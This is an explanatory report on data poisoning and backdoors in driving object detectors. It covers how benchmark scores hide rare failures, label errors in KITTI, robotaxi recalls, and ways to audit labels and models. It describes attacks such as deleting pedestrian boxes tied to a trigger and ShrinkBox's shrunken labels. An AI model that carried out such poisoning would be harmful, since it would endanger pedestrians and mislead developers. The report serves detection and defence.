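*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes two earlier attacks on image classifiers that come close to using brightness or colour as the trigger. One used a filter that gave the whole picture a grey tone, and the other used an artificial sunrise style that made pictures look brighter. So a classifier can learn to react to the overall look of an image. But the attackers applied both styles on a computer, and a real sunrise varies much more than a filter does.

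Tao and colleagues used 20 such attacks to guide a search for similar weaknesses in 56 models that other people had trained normally and published online. They found 315, with at least one in every model. In one image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture produced the same wrong class for 94% of a standard test set. Adding the word "tomatoes" to film reviews reversed another model's classification of 90% of them.

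The researchers call these weaknesses natural backdoors, although nobody planted them and they are more like adversarial examples. The researchers attribute them mainly to the composition of the training data. Someone still has to add the patch or the word, so the study doesn't show that ordinary weather would trigger such a failure. It does show that finding a pattern that reliably fools a model doesn't prove the model was poisoned.

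If a detector missed pedestrians in night rain, an attacker might have deleted their bounding boxes from the training data, or the dataset might have contained too few examples. Investigators could start by checking the training frames from rainy nights. If most pedestrians in those frames had boxes, a shortage of examples would be the more likely cause. If most of the boxes were missing, investigators would need to find out who labelled the frames and under what instructions.

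## Why do standard scores miss these failures?

Developers would find many of these failures quickly if they knew which road users to check, but they usually don't, so they rely on a drop in the overall score to reveal them. The score may hardly move if the affected group is small or if the benchmark's rules exclude that group. It may not move at all if the test data lacks the trigger or has the same faults as the training data. If the test labels are wrong, the benchmark can even count a failure as correct.

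### Ten pedestrians out of 10,000

Recall, the share of labelled objects that a detector finds, is the easiest score to split into groups. If a share *p* of the objects belongs to a rare group, then

$$\text{overall recall} = (1-p) \times \text{recall}_{\text{common}} + p \times \text{recall}_{\text{rare}}$$

Suppose a test set contains 10,000 labelled pedestrians, ten of them at night in rain, a share *p* of 0.001. A detector finds 90% of the ordinary pedestrians and eight of the ten in night rain, so its overall recall is 89.99%. If it later misses all ten, its overall recall falls to 89.91%. Even a fall from finding all ten to finding none would lower overall recall by only 0.1 points. If the group made up 10% of the test set, a fall in its recall from 80% to zero would lower overall recall by 8 points, and the developer would surely notice.

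In a mean over ten classes, a loss of 0.1 points for pedestrians shrinks to 0.01.

The overall AP can differ from the weighted average of each group's AP, because the grading software ranks all detections of a class together by confidence. A false alarm in one group therefore lowers the precision for every other group. In the earlier example with six boxes, the detector found four of five pedestrians, made two false alarms and had an AP of 0.68. If the missed pedestrian and both false alarms came from night-rain images, AP would be 0 for night rain and 1.00 for the other images. The average of these two scores, weighted by the number of pedestrians, is 0.80, which is higher than the overall AP of 0.68.

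How much a missed pedestrian lowers AP also depends on how confident the detector would otherwise have been. In the same example, missing the pedestrian detected with a confidence of 0.30 would lower AP by 0.13, while missing the one detected with a confidence of 0.95 would lower it by 0.23, more than her one-fifth share of the pedestrians. Missing 0.1% of objects can therefore lower AP by somewhat more than 0.1 points, but the drop is still tiny.

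Chance can produce differences of this size. Training usually involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different detectors. Suppose that for 100 of the 10,000 pedestrians, only one of the two detectors finds the person, and which one does is random. Their totals will typically differ by about 10, the square root of 100, which is 0.1 points of recall. Missing every pedestrian in night rain would lower recall by no more than that.

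The figure of 100 is an assumption, and a search found no measurements of how much driving detectors vary between runs. The KITTI leaderboard, *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*, gives a rough idea of how close scores can be. It lists seven methods in a row with car scores between 96.03% and 96.07%. These are different methods, not repeated runs of one, but a developer would be unlikely to investigate a difference of 0.1 points on such a list.

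The overall score also can't show whether the missed people have anything in common. Ten misses scattered across the test set lower recall as much as ten misses that all occur in night rain.

### Which objects do the benchmarks count?

KITTI sorts objects into three levels of difficulty and ranks detectors on the middle one, "Moderate", which excludes objects that are less than 25 pixels tall, more than 30% outside the image, or more than partly hidden. In an image from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 1.7-metre-tall pedestrian is 25 pixels tall at 68 metres. A car travelling at 20 metres per second would take 3.4 seconds to reach her, so it would still have time to detect her later.

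The other two limits can exclude people who are much closer. A cyclist beside the car may be mostly outside the image, and a child stepping out from behind a van may be mostly hidden. The "Hard" level includes more of these cases, but KITTI publishes its results only for reference, because people had failed to recognise about 2% of the boxes. The benchmark also doesn't count detections as false alarms in "don't care" areas, where annotators did not label individual objects.

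KITTI's organisers corrected a flaw in the benchmark's scoring in October 2019. Until then, the software averaged precision at 11 levels of recall, from 0 to 1. A single correct, confident box gave a precision of 1 at recall 0, so a detector that missed every other car still scored 1/11, or about 9%. *Disentangling Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2019) pointed out this flaw and noted that some recent methods for detecting cars in 3D from a single camera had scored lower than that. KITTI now uses 40 levels of recall.

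When defining the nuScenes detection task, Caesar and colleagues merged similar classes and removed those with fewer than 10,000 labels, so a detector could miss every object in a removed class without lowering its score. nuScenes includes recordings made at night and in rain, but the mean over its ten classes combines results from those conditions with all the others.

The nuScenes matching rule can also count a misplaced box as correct. If the detector places a pedestrian 3 metres to the side, on the pavement instead of in the road, the box is wrong at the thresholds of 0.5, 1 and 2 metres but correct at 4 metres. These rules matter beyond one dataset because researchers still use many of the standards that nuScenes set, according to *nuScenes Revisited* (2025).

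Third-party software for nuScenes can add its own exclusions. When it loads the labels, the mmdet3d toolbox drops boxes that contain no LiDAR points. The d3d package sets a value of 30 for traffic cones and barriers, apparently the distance in metres beyond which it ignores them.

The official rules in Waymo's *3D Detection* also exclude boxes without LiDAR points, so a person behind a parked van may not count even if her head is visible on camera. Objects with one to five points, and any that Waymo has marked as difficult, belong to the harder of two levels. The main ranking includes both levels, so it counts many objects with few points. Distant objects are the most likely to have too few points.

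| | KITTI | nuScenes | Waymo 3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main exclusions | Small, heavily hidden or largely out-of-frame objects; "don't care" areas | Classes with fewer than 10,000 labels | Boxes without LiDAR points; signs in the main ranking |
| Overlap or distance for a hit | IoU of 0.7 for cars, 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists | Centres within 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 metres | IoU of 0.7 for vehicles, 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists |
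| Averaging | Separate AP for each class | Mean over ten classes and four distances | Mean over three classes, with credit for correct heading |

Waymo also reports separate scores for objects closer than 35 metres, from 35 to 50 metres, and farther away, which makes it easier to notice a detector that fails at close range. But within each range and class, every counted object has the same weight. Abrecht and colleagues criticise standard evaluation for ignoring how much an object matters to the driving task.

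### Does the test set contain the problem?

If the trigger never appears in the test set, *p* is zero and so is the loss. This is likely when the trigger is rare. If one pedestrian in 100,000 carries it, a random test set of 10,000 pedestrians has about a 90% chance of containing no pedestrian with the trigger.

A test set can also contain the same corrupted labels as the training set. An attacker might delete the boxes that label 100 people with red umbrellas before the developer sets aside a random fifth of the data for testing. About 80 of the altered examples would go into the training set and 20 into the test set. When the poisoned detector ignores those 20 people, its output matches the test labels. A clean detector would find them, and the grading software would count up to 20 of these correct detections as false alarms.

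If the clean detector otherwise produced 9,000 correct boxes and 1,000 false alarms, the extra false alarms would lower its precision from 90.0% to 89.8%. The poisoned detector would avoid this loss, so the attack could make it look slightly better than the clean one. The same kind of fault helped ShrinkBox, because Shahzad and colleagues had shrunk the test labels as well.

Even without corruption, test data may be too similar to training data. Abrecht and colleagues warn that nearly identical images from one recording can end up in both sets. If a developer recorded ten frames per second and randomly assigned 80% of them to training, about 96% of the test frames would be a tenth of a second from a training frame. A detector could then do well on the few test frames of a rare condition because it had trained on the same street and the same people.

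Developers can avoid such copies by putting each recording entirely in either the training set or the test set. The Cityscapes dataset even assigns whole cities to one or the other. But splitting the data this way doesn't remove a fault that affects all the labels, such as one contractor labelling everything under the same faulty instructions.

An outside benchmark offers some protection, because an attacker who altered only the developer's own data couldn't change the benchmark's labels. KITTI's organisers also keep the test labels secret, and Waymo allows only three submissions every 30 days. But an outside test set may not contain the trigger either, and its labels may contain errors.

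### KITTI with new labels

In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled images from the well-known datasets KITTI, Cityscapes, COCO and PASCAL VOC. For KITTI, three annotators in turn marked every object of each class that they could find, including doubtful ones. Other steps added and checked the boxes, and at least 11 annotators then gave their opinion on each object's class. Penquitt and colleagues kept an object if one class received more than half of the support.

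KITTI's training images went from 39,597 labelled objects to 63,348, an increase of 60%. COCO gained 40%, PASCAL VOC 8.6% and Cityscapes 5.1%.

Experts then searched 600 random KITTI images for every visible object. The original labels had missed 41.5% of the objects, and the new labels had missed 11.6%. These figures include objects in the "don't care" areas, where KITTI's annotators had not labelled individual objects and the benchmark doesn't expect detections. Many of the missed objects were also very small.

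The table shows how much the count depends on these choices. Its percentages are the number of missing objects divided by the 39,597 original labels, whereas the 41.5% is a share of all visible objects. The two middle rows add together Penquitt and colleagues' separate counts for the training and validation images.

| Missing objects included | Number | Compared with original labels |
|---|---|---|
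| Any size, at least 50% agreement on class | 22,710 | 57.4% |
| The same, outside "don't care" areas | 6,650 | 16.8% |
| At least 25 pixels tall, 80% agreement, outside "don't care" areas | 1,287 | 3.3% |
| At least 40 pixels tall, 80% agreement, whole image | 961 | 2.4% |

The 3.3% figure is probably the fairest guide to KITTI's own ranking because it uses the same minimum height and leaves out the same areas, although it includes heavily hidden objects, which the ranking doesn't. The study's own stricter count, 2.4%, amounts to about one missing object in every eight images, each at least 40 pixels tall. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian who appears at least that tall in the image would be no more than about 43 metres away.

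When an object in the test set has no label, the benchmark counts a correct detection of it as a false alarm and does not penalise a detector for missing it. If the missing labels share a condition, such as dark clothing at night, the score favours detectors that fail in that condition.

Some of the differences reflect labelling conventions rather than mistakes. Penquitt and colleagues found no explicit labelling rules for KITTI, so they wrote their own after inspecting the dataset. Their new labels also missed objects. When they reviewed 849 boxes that appeared only in the original KITTI labels, they accepted 594 as real objects.

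### What happened to the scores?

On COCO, the best detector's mAP fell from 56.9 to 52.1 with the new labels. The changes on KITTI were much larger:

| Detector | mAP with original KITTI labels | mAP with new KITTI labels |
|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR-L | 78.5 | 27.3 |
| YOLOv8-L | 74.7 | 26.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 65.3 | 26.7 |
| Grounding DINO | 29.2 | 39.4 |

The first three had trained on KITTI's original labels, but Grounding DINO, which can detect classes named in text, had not. Penquitt and colleagues think its score rose because some detections previously counted as false alarms now matched labels. They also think the other three had adapted too closely to the original labels.

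Small missing objects can't explain the whole drop. On large objects alone, RT-DETR's score fell from 80.2 to 44.4. Differences in how the annotators assigned classes may have contributed. In the validation images, the new labels include 229 seated people, up from 40, and 433 trucks, up from 237. These classes are rare, but each has the same weight in mAP as cars.

The researchers also trained the three KITTI detectors on the new labels. The retrained detectors scored 36 to 44 points lower than the originals when tested on the original labels, and 27 to 34 points higher when tested on the new ones. Much of a KITTI score in these tests therefore reflects how well a detector has learned the labelling habits that the training and test labels share. Nobody had poisoned the data, but a planted fault could go unnoticed for the same reason. Penquitt and colleagues note that an independent comparison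 would need a third set of labels or another task.

### Are stable rankings enough?

Penquitt and colleagues conclude that better labels mainly change detectors' scores and leave their ranking largely stable. If so, a benchmark with faulty labels can still help a developer choose between detectors. The results on COCO and PASCAL VOC support this, since only detectors next to each other in the ranking of six swapped places.

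The two driving datasets support it less well. With the new labels, Grounding DINO moved from fourth place to first on KITTI and from fourth to second on Cityscapes. The order of the three detectors trained on KITTI hardly changed. RT-DETR stayed ahead, though YOLOv8 and Faster R-CNN were now level. A ranking may therefore be fairly reliable for comparing detectors trained on the same labels, but less reliable for comparing them with a model trained on other data.

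Scoring rules can also change which methods rank highest. *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Comparisons for Image-Based 3D Object Detection* (2023) reports that the leading methods on KITTI's 3D benchmark tend to perform poorly on nuScenes. The researchers applied each benchmark's style of scoring to the other's data and concluded that the difference in metrics was the main cause.

A stable ranking is not enough to judge safety, because it can show which of two detectors does better on average even if both miss everyone with a red umbrella. Abrecht and colleagues point out that two models with the same measured performance can have completely different weaknesses. A developer deciding whether a car is ready for the road needs to know how often its detector misses people in particular conditions, which a ranking doesn't measure.

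## Do detectors fail in rare cases without an attacker?

A detector can miss most of the unusual objects on a road even if no one poisoned its training data. *CODA* (2022) introduced a test set of 1,500 real driving scenes that contain rare objects, such as a dog crossing the street. Each scene has four of these objects on average, and the full set covers more than 30 categories. Standard detectors trained on large driving datasets scored at most 12.8% on this set. An open-world detector, which is designed to notice objects it has no class for, didn't find them reliably either.

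The 12.8% is a mean average recall (mAR), which usually averages recall over the same ten IoU thresholds as COCO's mAP. If it does here, the detectors may have missed fewer than 87% of the objects. A box with an IoU of 0.67 passes four of the ten thresholds, so a detector that drew such boxes around 32% of the objects and missed the rest would also score 12.8%. Finding only 32% of the objects would still be a very poor result.

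Ordinary labelling practice may explain some of these failures. Most driving detectors learn a fixed list of classes. If "dog" isn't on the list, nobody draws boxes around the dogs in the training images, and the detector learns to ignore them, just as it can learn to ignore people whose boxes an attacker has deleted.

The scenes in CODA are deliberately difficult, so the score doesn't measure how often a car would meet such an object. The score also dates from 2022. Detectors that accept class names as text, such as Grounding DINO, don't need a fixed list of classes and may do better.

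### Fog, snow and misaligned sensors

Bad weather makes even common objects harder to detect, because the sensors return less usable data about them. Meteorologists measure visibility in fog as the distance at which 5% of a beam of light remains. A LiDAR pulse has to reach the object and come back, so if the object is at distance *d* and the visibility is *V*, the share of the light that survives the fog is

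$$0.05^{\,2d/V}$$

In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, about 22% of the laser light survives the round trip to a pedestrian 25 metres away, 5% at 50 metres, and less than 1% at 80 metres. These figures are approximate because fog weakens infrared lasers and visible light slightly differently. Because of this loss, a person who returns many laser points on a clear night may return only a few in fog, or none. Fog droplets and snowflakes also reflect some of the light, which can add false points to the scan.

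How much this lowers a detector's score depends on the detector and its training data. As a rough guide, the Waymo baseline scored much lower on distant pedestrians, who also return few laser points.

Sensor faults can do similar damage in good weather, as Tahiraj and colleagues' tests with a misaligned LiDAR showed.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and had street lighting. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct what its software did.

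The car first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash, from roughly 100 metres away, while travelling at 45 mph (72 km/h). The software classified her as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist. It tracked her until the crash but didn't correctly predict her path or slow down for her.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software determined that a collision was imminent and normal braking couldn't prevent it. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard when that would only make a crash less severe. The system relied on the human operator to take over, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up only about a second before the impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h). The car also had Volvo's own system for avoiding pedestrians, but it was off during Uber's tests.

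Even then, hard braking might have greatly reduced the speed of impact. At 39 mph, a car covers about 21 metres in 1.2 seconds. If the brakes had taken 0.3 seconds to respond and then slowed the car by 7 metres per second every second, it would have hit her at about 20 mph (33 km/h).

The detector found Herzberg but got her class wrong. This matters because software may predict that a vehicle will follow its lane but that a pedestrian will cross it. Herzberg was crossing outside a crosswalk, and the NTSB found that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" (Fortune, 2019). The failure therefore began in perception and continued through prediction and planning. The NTSB also criticised Uber's safety culture, including its decision to remove the second operator from its test cars.

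### Robotaxi recalls in 2025 and 2026

More recent failures involve driverless taxis already in service. The table lists how many vehicles each recall covered, which is far more than the number that failed. Because the cars run the same software, a company can recall its whole fleet after a single incident.

| Recall | Vehicles | What happened | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, school buses (December 2025) | 3,067 | Cars stopped for a bus, then drove on too soon | Prediction and planning |
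| Waymo, flooded roads (May 2026) | 3,791 | A car slowed for flood water but didn't stop | Planning |
| Waymo, freeway construction (June 2026) | 3,871 | Cars drove into closed ramps and lanes | Perception, planning or both |
| Zoox, heavy smoke (July 2026) | 105 | A car drove into a fire scene | Mainly perception |

The flood recall is the clearest planning failure. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reported that an empty car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road on 20 April. The car detected that the water might be too deep but carried on at a lower speed, so a better detector wouldn't have helped. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. In its reply, NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still under development and required Waymo to submit an amended report.

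The construction-zone recall is harder to classify. Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 13 events. In April, six cars in Phoenix didn't recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them, which looks like a perception failure. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo said that in those cases the software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The software update addressed both possible causes and made cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone.

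Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June and had updated all its driverless cars by 29 June. But in early November, three of its taxis entered another construction closure near Burlingame, California. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the state banned the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. The California Department of Motor Vehicles noted that the new incidents occurred after Waymo took corrective action.

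Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips elsewhere and filed two more recalls, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy. The other followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked the officer from view. The recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

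Zoox's recall followed a single event on 20 June, when an empty taxi encountered heavy smoke that hid a fire scene where nobody had yet placed cones. The taxi entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox stated that its software might not "detect and respond to" heavy smoke. That makes it mainly a perception failure, although more cautious planning could have slowed the car earlier when visibility fell.

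Zoox released an update on 15 July. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) adds that the top US car-safety official had warned a week earlier of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders. The recall didn't lead to a lasting ban, and in a 2026 notice NHTSA granted Zoox a two-year exemption from certain federal vehicle rules from 31 July.

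### Why did Waymos drive past school buses?

The school-bus recall came with the most detailed explanation. Waymo had programmed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including buses. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on while the bus still had its stop arm out, because the car calculated that it was in the way, not because it failed to detect the bus.

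Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025 and said it believed its cars now did better than human drivers in these situations. But the Austin school district reported five more incidents that month, after the software changes, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026 because most of the incidents had happened after the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

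The later incidents may not all have the same cause. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) describes one in which a remote operator in Michigan misidentified a school bus, a mistake that retraining a detector wouldn't prevent.

None of these events is evidence of poisoning. The known details point to design choices, software changes, human error and unfamiliar conditions. But the public record rarely covers the training data. The space for the cause of a defect on NHTSA's form is blank in all four notices, although Waymo explained the school-bus fault elsewhere on the form. Outsiders can't tell whether the software failed to recognise smoke and ramp closures because of too few training examples, wrong labels or some other fault.

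### How could an investigator tell an attack from an accident?

Suppose a robotaxi hits a pedestrian on a rainy night because its detector missed her. The detector's output and the crash would be the same whether the cause was sabotaged labels, careless labelling or too few recordings of rainy nights.

To tell whether the detector failed at all, investigators would first need the car's recordings, including the raw sensor data, every detection with its confidence, the tracks, the planned path and the software version. If the detector had detected the object with high confidence and the car had driven on anyway, poisoned detector data would be an unlikely explanation. Uber's car kept such records, so the NTSB could time its errors to a tenth of a second. But to find out why the software classified Herzberg as a vehicle, investigators would also need the model and its training data.

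Investigators who had the exact version of the model could run it again on the recorded frames. If the pedestrian was holding a red umbrella, they could edit it out and check whether the detector found her. They could also add the umbrella to pedestrians in other scenes. If the detector missed pedestrians with the umbrella but found them without it, the investigators would suspect a backdoor or an adversarial example. If the misses depended on the rain instead, poisoned labels and a shortage of data would both remain possible.

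The investigators would then have to look at the training set as it was when the developer trained that version. If 161 of its 200 pedestrians in night rain had no box, as in the earlier example, chance could hardly explain the missing boxes, but a badly worded labeling instruction could, so the number alone wouldn't prove an attack.

If the label history showed that a single account had deleted the boxes after a reviewer approved them, sabotage would become much more likely. Investigators could then use access logs to find out whether the account's owner was responsible or someone had stolen the password. A clean-label attack would leave no trace in the labels, so investigators would have to compare the recordings with untouched originals or with checksums from the day of the drive.

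They could also restore the missing boxes and train the detector again. If several retrained versions all found the pedestrian, and several trained on the faulty labels all missed her, the labels probably caused the failure. However, this experiment could not show whether someone deleted the boxes maliciously or by mistake.

Investigators should also consider how common each explanation is. Bayes' rule gives the odds of an attack after new evidence:

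$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{attack})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{accident})}$$

This illustration assumes that poisoning causes one in 1,000 such failures. If missing labels concentrated in one group are 20 times as likely after an attack as after an accident, finding them raises the probability of an attack from 0.1% to only about 2%. If the complete evidence, including deletions made from a stolen account after review, is 5,000 times as likely after an attack, the probability rises to about 83%. Nobody knows the real numbers, but with no confirmed attack on driving data and many ordinary failures on record, an unexplained miss is weak evidence of poisoning.

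Good records let Waymo compare incidents over time and link the behaviour described in its school-bus notice to one change in one release. A developer who recorded just as carefully which data went into each detector could do the same if a detector suddenly began missing pedestrians. The new data in that release would be the first thing to check, although the school-bus case shows that an ordinary update can also introduce a serious fault.

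### Do robotaxis still crash less than people?

These failures should be weighed against the millions of miles robotaxis drive without a serious crash. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, but that the company's crash rate per million miles is falling, according to the newspaper's analysis of federal data. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers.

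The 95% figure is the company's own, and any such comparison depends on which human drivers are used. Robotaxis mostly drive in cities, and their operators can keep them away from dangerous conditions, as Waymo did after the flood. A fair comparison would use people driving on the same kinds of roads in the same weather. Minor crashes are especially hard to compare because robotaxi companies have to report crashes that private drivers might not.

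Dividing crashes by miles driven can also mislead. According to a paper from the California State Assembly, self-driving companies reported 927 crashes to NHTSA in 12 months, and Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. These figures don't give a valid crash rate because the crash count includes many companies, while the mileage is Waymo's alone and covers a different period.

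Even if the 95% is accurate, it leaves room for a severe weakness in rare conditions. Set the human crash rate at 1 in all conditions, and suppose that a robotaxi's rate is 0.05 in ordinary driving and 10 in some rare condition that makes up 0.1% of its miles. Its average is

$$0.999 \times 0.05 + 0.001 \times 10 \approx 0.06$$

The robotaxi would still have 94% fewer crashes than human drivers overall, even though it crashed ten times as often as they did in the rare condition. An overall crash rate of 0.05 times the human rate does limit the rate in the rare condition to at most 0.05 ÷ 0.001, or 50 times the human rate. For a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a human driver on an ordinary day, the average is more useful than the rare-condition rate, but it is less reassuring for a firefighter working in heavy smoke.

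Measuring the rare condition directly takes a lot of driving. If 0.1% of Waymo's 61.5 million miles in California were driven in that condition, that would be 61,500 miles. Having no crashes in *n* miles shows, with 95% confidence, only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*, which here is one crash every 20,500 miles. At that rate, a person who drives 12,000 miles a year would have a serious crash about every 20 months, so even a perfect record over those 61,500 miles couldn't show that the robotaxi was safe in that condition.

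Crash rates also leave out dangerous mistakes that don't cause a crash. For example, Waymo knew of 12 citations from the fault that let its cars drive past stopped school buses, but it reported no collisions from that fault that would count toward its crash rate.

Cars in a fleet can also make mistakes in groups. Seven Waymos drove into closed lanes in the Bay Area on the same day, whereas a human driver who misreads a row of cones doesn't usually cause other drivers to misread it. A fleet with a poisoned detector would have this problem too, because every car would have the same backdoor.

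## Can inspection find poisoned data or a poisoned model?

A developer can look for poisoning before installing the detector in any car, first in the labels and recordings, then in the trained model. Most of these checks require something the attacker hasn't corrupted, such as a second set of labels or a detector trained on other data.

### A second opinion on the labels

The most direct check is to have other people label the same frames without seeing the existing boxes. If someone has deleted the box around a woman with a red umbrella, a new annotator will probably draw a new one. But relabelling every frame takes a lot of time. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, relabelled some of KITTI's pedestrians and timed the work. Drawing a box took 44 seconds on average. Confirming what was in it took another 125 seconds in their most careful procedure,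 which collected about 48 answers per box.

Penquitt and colleagues found that low-quality relabelling added more errors than it removed. The quickest procedure asked 11 people whether the object in a box was a pedestrian, which took 38 seconds per box and introduced several hundred errors. Asking separately whether the object was a real human and what the person was doing gave better labels. A developer who suspects poisoning therefore shouldn't just order a quick round of corrections.

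Reviewers may also accept a label because it is already there. In their 2026 relabelling project, Penquitt and colleagues compared people's answers with and without a suggested class. Suggesting a class raised support for it by about 17 percentage points for kitchen objects in COCO and 7 points in PASCAL VOC. They found no such effect on KITTI, perhaps because street objects are easier to recognise.

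Repeated labelling misses clean-label attacks, as well as any rule planted in the instructions if the new annotators follow it too.

### Do the boxes agree over time and between sensors?

Pedestrians don't disappear for a tenth of a second and then come back, so software can flag a box that is missing from one frame but present in the frames before and after. It can also flag objects that appear only briefly, or three boxes that overlap. These rules catch an attacker who alters scattered frames, but not one who deletes a pedestrian from the whole recording.

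Comparing sensors could expose ShrinkBox, the attack that makes a car seem about 5 metres too far away. Software can take the distance *d* from the laser label, rearrange the box-height formula to estimate the car's real height as *hd*/*f*, and compare that estimate with the height the label records directly. For the 1.5-metre car in the earlier example, the shrunken box gives an estimate of 1.2 metres when the car is 20 metres away and 1.33 metres when it is 40 metres away.

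An annotator who draws the top and bottom edges one pixel too far in would change the implied height at 40 metres by only 0.08 metres, about half the gap that ShrinkBox causes. A single gap of ShrinkBox's size could still be an honest mistake, but hundreds that all correspond to 5 metres would be hard to explain that way. The check fails if the attacker shrinks the laser boxes to match.

### How Fixy finds missing objects

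Rules like these are hard to write by hand because someone has to decide how strange a box must be before a person checks it. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) describes Fixy, a system that learns from existing labels what normal objects look like.

Fixy first runs a LiDAR detector over the recordings. It treats a detection and a human label as the same object if their IoU is above 0.5, and it links overlapping boxes from frame to frame into a track. From the existing labels, it learns how common each box volume and speed is for each class. For example, a car is much more likely to be moving at 30 mph than at 300 mph.

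To look for objects that annotators missed, Fixy sets aside every track that includes a human label, along with tracks of only one or two boxes. The remaining tracks contain only detections. Fixy ranks them by how normal they look, using the average

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

where each *p* says how common one measured volume or speed is. In an example from Kang and colleagues, the detector finds a truck in two frames, with volumes of 44.8 and 45.9 cubic metres and a speed of 2 metres per second. The corresponding values of *p* are 0.37, 0.39 and 0.21, which gives a score of −1.17. A false detection whose box changed size from frame to frame would usually score lower. The highest-ranked tracks behave like real objects but have no label, so an auditor looks at those first.

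Kang and colleagues tried Fixy on 46 scenes from a public driving dataset from Lyft. Professional annotators had labelled the scenes, but a manual search found objects they had missed in 32 of them. For each of those 32 scenes, Fixy's ten highest-ranked suggestions included at least one real error. On average, 69% of those suggestions were real errors, compared with 32% to 39% for a handwritten rule.

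The Lyft data had so many errors that the researchers couldn't count them all. To measure how many Fixy missed, they exhaustively searched one 15-second scene from their own data. They found 24 unlabelled objects, and Fixy had found 18 of them. One scene is very little evidence for a general rate. Fixy also found a motorcycle that an earlier audit had overlooked because other vehicles hid it except for a fraction of a second.

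Fixy can report a missing pedestrian only if its detector finds her. If the developer trained that detector on the poisoned labels, it may also ignore people with red umbrellas, leaving Fixy no track to rank. A detector trained on another company's data would be a better choice. Fixy also learns what is normal from the existing labels, so a fault that affects most of them will look normal.

### Label-checking tools on real errors

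Other tools rank suspicious labels in single images. The 2025 KITTI study tested how many errors these tools could find. Penquitt and colleagues relabelled 1,497 images that originally had 896 pedestrian labels. They counted 97 pedestrians with no label and 109 whose box fitted badly, with an IoU below 0.5. These counts include only people at least 25 pixels tall, with strong agreement among annotators, and exclude the "don't care" areas. Dividing the 206 errors by the sum of errors and original labels gives the study's main figure, that at least 18% of the labels were missing or inaccurate. Under the loosest conditions, the figure was 49%.

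"At least" is slightly too strong. For people at least 40 pixels tall, the study lists 129 errors, which would be about 13% by the same calculation.

The tools start from the boxes that a detector outputs, so they can't flag a person the detector never found. With the "don't care" areas included, the relabelled images contained 330 errors. One detector, YOLOX, output boxes for 186 of them, and another, Cascade R-CNN, for 260. However well a tool ranked those boxes, it would miss 44% of the errors with YOLOX and 21% with Cascade R-CNN. With smaller objects included too, up to 66% of the errors went undetected.

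In 2026, Penquitt and colleagues compared several tools on the much larger set of errors that their relabelling had uncovered. ObjectLab scores how well the labels agree with a detector's boxes. MetaDetect uses a second model to estimate which unmatched detections are probably correct, and loss inspection flags labels that produce a high loss. They also tried simply sorting the unmatched detections by confidence. Precision is the share of flagged boxes that were real label errors, recall is the share of errors flagged, and F1 combines the two, with 100 as the best score.

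| Method on KITTI | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by detector confidence | 56.6% | 62.3% | 59.3 |
| ObjectLab | 41.0% | 33.5% | 36.9 |
| MetaDetect | 51.2% | 15.9% | 24.3 |
| Loss inspection | 21.3% | 24.8% | 22.9 |
| Review every unmatched detection | 1.8% | 99.99% | 3.5 |

Sorting by confidence also did best on the other three datasets. Reviewing every box finds nearly all the errors, but a person would have to look at about 56 boxes for each error found. On Cityscapes, whose original labels were more complete than KITTI's, the best method had an F1 of only 34.2. These scores may be too high, because the researchers chose each method's cut-off using the correct answers.

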